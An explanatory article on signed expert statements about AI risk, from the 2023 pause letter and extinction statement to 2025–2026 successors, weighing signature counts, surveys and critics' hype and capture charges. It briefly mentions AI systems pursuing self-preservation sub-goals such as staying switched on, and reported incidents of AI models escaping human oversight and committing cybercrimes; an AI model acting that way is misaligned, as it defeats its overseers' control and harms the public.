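# Signed expert statements on AI risk: the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and their critics

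## What did the statements say, and who signed them?

Signed expert statements on AI risk are short public texts in which researchers, executives and other prominent people warn that artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, or ask for steps to prevent it. Two published in 2023 made the form famous. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter, which asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit with a similar purpose, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither contained new research. They were persuasive because of who signed them, so both were appeals to authority,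 meaning arguments that a claim is true, or deserves serious attention, because experts assert it.

### The pause letter

FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week before it became public. The letter asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers. If they did not pause quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

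*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter addressed a very small number of developers, and that other AI research and products already on the market could continue. The letter itself did not say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested the total computation used in a training run as a rough proxy, so that a pause might apply above some threshold. Fortune (2023) pointed out in its first report that the letter also did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

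The drafters' main reason was that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might come to replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last two questions concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so a person worried only about misinformation or unemployment could also find a reason to sign. To support their case, the drafters quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to build them grew, to which FLI replied, "That point is now."

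During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI wanted policymakers to work in parallel on a longer list:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
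- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

FLI conceded in its FAQ that all this would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would help build the political will.

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, reports that FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. Some signatories did not want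 a pause.

Headlines mostly named other signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* noted that Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did. Vice also collected early criticism, including a tweet by the linguist Emily Bender, co-author of the first paper on FLI's reference list, who called the letter "dripping with #Aihype". This criticism, the hype charge, is that warnings of catastrophe exaggerate what AI can do and so advertise it.

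### Signature counts and false names

Published signature counts for the pause letter range from about 1,100 to over 50,000. On 31 March 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported more than 1,800 signatures, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000 people. The counts differed because FLI was still collecting signatures but had stopped adding them to the public list until its staff could check them. Reuters counted the names on the public list, while FLI counted the names it had received.

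The reported signature totals also differ, probably for a similar reason. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures less than two months after the letter was published. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave "more than 30,000" on FLI's behalf, and FLI's own page shows 31,810. The total could only have fallen by a third if someone removed names or started counting something else. Most likely, 50,000 people filled in the form and about 32,000 entries passed checks, but this is an inference. The lower figure is safer to cite because FLI itself displays it.

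FLI began checking signatures late because the letter leaked. It had sent the letter to journalists under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters reached the form before FLI was ready. The names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared at the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Other fake signatures used the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI paused the display of new names and vouched for those near the top, which it had verified directly.

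False signatures mattered more here than they would have on an ordinary petition, because the letter relied on who had signed it to persuade readers. For a few hours, Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop. People working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it".

### The extinction statement

CAIS published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement.

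CAIS explained in that preamble that it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text would make this easier. The statement would also create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries in private learns from such a list that her colleagues worry too, and that they can now see the same of her. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, also thought a longer statement could bury its message and that "people might object to small details". The pause letter had run into this problem. Mostaque signed it but tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

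CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The heads of three leading labs signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did senior people at Microsoft and scientists who had built some of the best-known systems, such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and David Silver of Google DeepMind. The press release lists three Turing laureates, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, and the statement's page adds a fourth, Joseph Sifakis. CAIS listed Hinton and Bengio under "AI Scientists" but put Hellman and Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures", treating them as distinguished in computing generally rather than as experts in AI.

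The second group also included Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, and specialists in disarmament and climate science. Several professors at Chinese institutions signed as AI scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign, as CAIS specifically noted.

### Who signed one and not the other

People who signed the pause letter committed themselves, at least on paper, to a threshold and a length for the pause, and to a fallback role for governments. Those who signed the extinction statement only had to agree on how the risk of extinction from AI should rank as a priority, without giving a probability or a date, or proposing a remedy. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it, and so could one who put it at one in two.

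That difference largely explains why some lab leaders signed only the extinction statement. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The extinction statement had even less nuance, as Meyer remarked, but it did not call for a pause, so Altman could sign it without delaying any training runs. Hassabis and Amodei also signed only the extinction statement. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both.

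How much each statement asked of its signatories does not explain every absence. Hinton signed only the extinction statement, but he had worked at Google until that spring and, by Meyer's account, had avoided criticising any company while he was there. Musk and Wozniak had already signed the more demanding pause letter, yet they were not among the signatories of the extinction statement at its launch.

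Meyer objected that the extinction statement drew attention to possible long-term dangers and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. This is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention and resources from harms AI does now.

### The Statement on Superintelligence (2025)

FLI published another statement on 22 October 2025, this time keeping it short, as CAIS had. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, repeats CAIS's phrase about creating common knowledge, but applies it to people "who oppose a rush to superintelligence".

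The request is larger than that of 2023 because the prohibition would last until certain conditions were met, whereas the pause letter set a time period. FLI did not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents. The definition of superintelligence also varies slightly. The preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), in the version now on FLI's site, refers to "most" cognitive tasks, which would bring a prohibition into force sooner. Russell, who signed, interpreted the text mildly, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a demand for adequate safety measures.

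Wozniak and Hinton, who had each been on only one of the 2023 lists at launch, both signed, as did Bengio. FLI also gathered signatures from people with no technical standing in AI, including Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Nobel laureates in fields such as physics and economics. Their signatures are weak evidence on a technical question, but better evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party and religious lines, which bears on the second of FLI's two conditions. FLI reported in its newsletter that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, but the company executives it singled out were Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the heads of those labs. It put the total at almost 65,000 signatures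 in the newsletter, and its count has since reached 134,015.

### Pacing the Frontier (2026)

Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026. The signatories started from the fact that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems build better ones. Progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning the most advanced AI at any given time. As Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they wanted to make a later slowdown possible and were not yet asking for one.

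The list had 1,134 names on the first day and, by Willison's (2026) count, 1,324 on 2 August. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first evening, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 533 of the signatories, nearly half, worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. On the list, 267 people signed anonymously, so readers have to take the organisers' word for almost a quarter of it. The best-known signatories were Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, but the list also includes a recruiter and an account executive.

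These signatories had inside knowledge. They work where the automation is happening, and some of them direct it. Their salaries, and often the value of their shares, also depend on it. Two of them, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, had signed the extinction statement in 2023 as Berkeley professors. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* as vice-presidents at Google and Meta.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When firms help write a request for government action on their own industry, it is natural to suspect regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape regulation to serve themselves rather than the public.

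The drafters seem to have weakened their claims somewhat to gain broader support. thezvi, who admires the letter, reads it this way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They separated preparing for a slowdown from calling for one, replaced "pause" with "pacing", and did not state the full scale of the danger or use the word "extinction".

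## What does a list of expert signatures prove?

When the authority appealed to is an expert's, as in the 2023 statements, philosophers speak of an argument from expert opinion. Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out its form: someone is an expert in a field and asserts a claim belonging to that field, so we have a reason to accept the claim. Logic textbooks long classed such arguments as fallacies. Walton thinks many are reasonable but defeasible, meaning that they hold until someone raises a doubt their user can't answer. He lists six questions for a layperson to ask:

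- Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
- Field: is the source an expert in the field the claim belongs to?
- Opinion: what did the source assert that implies the claim?
- Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable?
- Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence?

In Walton's model, a critic who doubts an expert's reliability, or thinks that other experts disagree, has to give some evidence for it. A critic who asks what the expert's opinion is based on doesn't need any evidence, and the argument fails if the question isn't answered.

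The extinction statement has signatories with strong expertise, including Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. But a critic has some grounds to question the signatories' trustworthiness, since several ran companies that build AI.

The extinction statement is weakest on backup evidence, because CAIS offered none. Some signatories had argued their case at length elsewhere, but a reader who looks up those arguments is relying on them and not on the signatures. The arguments also concern systems that do not exist yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. One person quoted in the article says that people who put odds on catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling."

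The signatories gave no probability, so it is easy to overstate what they asserted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed as support for a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat. A list that includes only people who agreed cannot show a consensus. The paper also cites a survey, which is better suited to showing one.

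Other experts disagree widely about the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Worried researchers also disagree with one another. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates of the risk of extinction from current and former staff of leading labs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

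### Forecasting is a different skill

CAIS's sentence combines a forecast of what powerful AI might do with a judgement about how the world should rank the dangers it faces. Someone who builds AI knows a great deal about how current systems behave, but it is less clear that this knowledge helps with the forecast. A specialist in pandemics or disarmament has at least as much standing to rank the dangers.

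AI researchers' own predictions give some reason to doubt their forecasting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, asked when machines could do every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, which put the theorems in the 2040s at the earliest. But by October 2026, Le Monde was reporting OpenAI's "latest blow to mathematicians", in a headline cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The researchers had underestimated AI in that case, so their weakness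 as forecasters is a reason to put less weight on their numbers in either direction, not to think the danger is smaller than they say.

Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, give lower figures. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. It isn't obvious whom to believe, because superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

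There is also a dispute about which AI researchers are the relevant experts. Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field suspects they would worry more if they knew the arguments. The pattern may also arise because people who find the arguments weak have little reason to learn the vocabulary, while those who find them strong are more likely to go into safety research. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

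### When a second opinion adds nothing

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), shows why 350 signatures should not necessarily move us a great deal, even if one signatory is expert enough to move us a little.

Goldman measures the worth of an expert's opinion as the probability that she holds it if it is true, divided by the probability that she holds it if it is false. If this ratio is two, learning her opinion doubles the odds that the claim is true. If ten such experts reach the same opinion independently, the odds double ten times, rising by a factor of 1,024. But if nine of them are disciples who believe whatever the first believes, they would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence and the odds still only double.

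The disciples need not be slavish. Someone who adopts a colleague's view 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if he is just as likely to adopt it when it is false. Goldman calls him a non-discriminating reflector. What makes a second expert, Y, worth hearing after a first, X, is this condition on a claim H:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

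An expert Y can be partly independent of an expert X by working from separate evidence, or by testing X's reasons against objections X had not considered. Goldman is willing to presume that scientists are partly independent, because they criticise one another. He still denies that the larger camp must be right, since a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a bigger one.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. An exception might arise, for example, if a researcher defers to Hinton because she has checked how often he was right before. She has exercised some judgement, so her deference is a small piece of evidence about him.

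The signatories of the extinction statement were only partly independent of one another. Some worked for the same company, and many knew each other's work. A researcher who had long held the view privately and signed once it felt safe, as CAIS hoped some would, adds her own judgement, while one who signed because Hinton had adds very little, and a reader of the list cannot tell which is which. The problem is worse for the employees' statement of 2026, because nearly half its signatories worked at Anthropic and presumably heard many of the same arguments there.

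### The missing denominator

Even if every signatory decided independently, readers cannot tell from the list what share of the field agrees, because it leaves out everyone who did not sign. Suppose an organiser collects 350 signatures in a field of 10,000 researchers. If 5% of the field agrees with the text, the organiser has signed up 70% of the 500 who agree. If 50% agrees, the organiser has signed up 7% of 5,000. Either could produce the same list of 350 names, depending on the organiser's effort and contacts.

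The list shows only that at least 3.5% of the field agrees, provided that every signatory belongs to the field and means what they signed. Organisers could narrow the range of possible support by publishing how many people they invited and how many declined.

Self-selection can shift opinion figures a long way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the organisers adapted one of Grace and colleagues' questions about the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, while the median AI researcher in 2023 had said 5%. The wording differed slightly, the audience was not a sample of researchers, and AI had advanced in the meantime. But neither the people who attend an event about extinction nor those who sign a statement about it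 are a representative sample.

A small group with fixed membership avoids this difficulty. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. The prize committee chose them years before the extinction statement and for other reasons. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and LeCun, who plainly disagreed, did not. If the three were random draws from a field in which 5% agreed, the chance that at least two would agree would be under 1%. If half the field agreed, it would be 50%. On the assumption of random draws, we learn more about opinion in the field from these three people than from an anonymous list of 350.

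The assumption is generous. Laureates are older and more eminent than most researchers, and Hinton and Bengio have known each other's thinking for decades, so their judgements are not fully separate. A writer can also choose which small group to mention.

### What signatories of the pause letter meant

Not everyone who signs a text agrees with it. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

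Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. These people signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, others to push regulators to act or to alert the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said he had weighed the letter up and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

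This student paper was not peer reviewed, and its interviewees were those who chose to reply, so it cannot show what proportion of all signatories thought as Vardi did. But a few such cases are enough to show that signing the pause letter did not imply agreement with its contents. A signature is better evidence of what the signatory wanted to happen next, which was usually more attention to AI's dangers.

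The extinction statement, at one sentence, is less open to this problem.

### What surveys find

People who run a survey decide whom to ask before they know the answers, and can report how many did not reply. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 15% of those contacted took part. One question was about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about that bad. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

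These answers are now three years old and predate most of the AI in use today. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. However, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark in November 2026.

Some researchers suspect that the survey was biased towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that AI Impacts has received money from funders that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement known for its concern about AI catastrophe. The results would also exaggerate worry if worried people were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance, and they found no large bias. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,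 roughly estimated the possible error in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would still be about 20%, rather than about 40%. Nobody can do the same calculation for a list of signatures.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, 47% of respondents put the probability above 10%. When they asked other respondents only about humans failing to control AI, one of those routes, 51% did. The difference could be chance, but the narrower question should have produced a lower figure. Answers to Field's survey were also in tension with each other. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that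 such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to show something quite different. The team identified 165,226 people who had recently published AI papers and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in summer 2024. About 7.6% began the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4% of answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". *Nature* discussed the survey in April 2026 under the headline "AI doom warnings are getting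 louder. Are they realistic?"

That conclusion is too strong, because the team coded worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and had further categories for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a minority, but larger than the 3% in the paper's abstract.

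More importantly, a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely she thinks any outcome is. A researcher may think AI is almost certain to spread misinformation and 5% likely to lead to extinction. If she can name only one worry, she can reasonably choose misinformation, because it is happening now and she might be able to do something about it. If a survey asks her for the probability of extinction, she answers 5%. Grace and colleagues' respondents combined these views, and 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

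Questions about probability have the opposite weakness. People give a number even when they have hardly considered the matter, and only about 10% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions hide researchers' uncertainty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI labs, where "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders take it as they would take the same figure from an aircraft manufacturer. Estimates also depend on how harm is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but the definition of catastrophic included losses of over $100 billion.

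None of these surveys measured researchers' agreement with CAIS's sentence itself. The closest question may be Grace and colleagues' one about safety research, which 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise more, though people can want that for many reasons besides extinction. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues also cite, 36% of language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. On this evidence, serious concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers but is not a consensus, and it is not the main worry for most of them.

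### Price's low bar

Perhaps we don't need a consensus among experts to take a risk seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was replying to a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk.

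Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. A sceptic therefore needs extraordinary certainty to set the risk aside, far more than an expert needs to raise it.

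The surveys support his arithmetic. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the lowest median estimate above, and it is 38,000 times Price's limit. A risk per flight is not really comparable to a risk to humanity over most of a century, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap of that size. It also doesn't matter much for this purpose whether 5% or 50% of the field agrees.

A familiar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Both answers raise Walton's questions again, because we still have to decide who counts as an expert on this risk, and the probabilities come from the people whose judgement is in doubt. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of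 existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates fell sharply when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Experts' estimates may vary less, but their size probably also depends in part on how the question is asked.

The Challenger engineers also had advantages that AI researchers lack, as Price partly concedes. They knew the system whose failure they predicted, and their managers needed to postpone only one launch.

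Price's rule works best as a reason to investigate. Investigating takes little effort compared with the possible loss, so a few credible experts are enough to justify it. The rule is less useful for requests that demand large sacrifices. A long halt to AI development would have drawbacks of its own, and someone who expects AI to prevent other disasters can use the same rule to argue against delay. Even making AI risk a global priority, as CAIS asked, takes money and attention from something else. Price accepts that both are limited and recommends dealing with AI's present and future risks together, but a government can't use his rule to decide how to divide those resources. A researcher could agree with him that the risk of extinction from AI deserves serious consideration and still have reason not to sign.

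## Were the warnings hype or self-interest?

Many critics of the 2023 statements questioned the motives behind them, a concern that falls under Walton's question about trustworthiness. The hype charge is that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The separate capture charge is that the warnings build support for regulation that large AI companies can afford but smaller rivals can't. A company could be guilty of only one, since hype can benefit it even if no legislature acts, while capture requires a law.

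### The hype charge

The best-known reply to the pause letter came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), about the harms of large language models. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these first. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the recommendations.

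Their objection was partly about responsibility. People who describe a program as a mind are likely to trust its output too much and to blame the program, not its makers, when something goes wrong. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traced AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". The largest listed supporter was the Musk Foundation, which gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

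Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the pause letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". For example, FLI feared that machines would flood the world with propaganda, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about people relying on chatbots that get facts wrong. They thought that exaggerating what AI could do would help the companies FLI wanted to restrain. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms.

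After CAIS published the extinction statement, the press asked more directly whether it was a marketing ploy. *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) cited a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for an executive like Altman. An essay in Undark applied the argument to scientists, saying they can show that their work matters by persuading the public that it could end human existence.

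This mechanism is plausible, partly because a warning about extinction differs from most warnings about a product. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer can protect himself by not buying them, but a business that learns AI might kill everyone is in the same danger whether or not it buys a chatbot. The warning therefore gives the business no reason to cancel its subscription and some reason to think the chatbot is impressive. Still, none of these critics identified an investor or customer whom a warning had won over, and the mechanism's plausibility doesn't show how much effect it had.

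Critics who call the warnings hype also claim that they overstate the technology, and developments since 2023 have weakened that claim. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now wrote most of the leading AI companies' code. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which do not sell AI, were among the organisations that signed an open letter to the US Senate in September 2026, published by ARI (2026). The signatories cited that summer's incidents of AI models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. This evidence does not show that AI will cause extinction, but it makes powerful AI systems harder to dismiss as imaginary.

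### The capture charge

Regulation can protect large companies when much of the cost of complying with it is fixed. If a licence to train AI models cost $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, may earn no revenue from them. They also can't comply with a rule that makes them control what users do, because they have given up that control.

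The main evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, suspected a link between the extinction statement and such calls for regulation, and noted that CAIS's funding was opaque. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation in the same way, and gained a say when legislators wrote the laws.

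Other critics were blunter. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". That month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" aimed at regulatory capture. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told the Guardian that the AI leaders issuing warnings were "the people who could actually pause it if they wanted to". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued more generally that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

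Altman's testimony does not fully fit the charge of self-interest. He also told the senators that new rules should not slow small companies, researchers and open-source projects, and a licence that applies only above a high threshold would mostly burden OpenAI and its largest competitors. The threshold might have been lowered later, or open-source developers might have reached it, but he did not ask for the rule that would have hurt them most. Some of the accusers had interests of their own. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models.

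It is also suspiciously easy to find a selfish motive for any position. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Diomidis Spinellis objected that a pause would hold back OpenAI while other companies, many of which employed signatories, caught up. Two months later, a critic quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) objected that the extinction statement did not call for a pause, which would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead. Both may be right, since different people benefited in each case. But if asking for a pause and not asking for one both count as evidence of self-interest, critics need other evidence to tell selfish signatories from sincere ones.

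### Motives and evidence

Most signatories did not run or work for an AI company. The Los Angeles Times noted that no executives of the major AI companies had backed the pause letter. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed the extinction statement. Many were professors. Alarm may bring academics grants and attention, but most of them would not benefit from rules that burdened open-source developers. Such rules would inconvenience those who use open models in their research.

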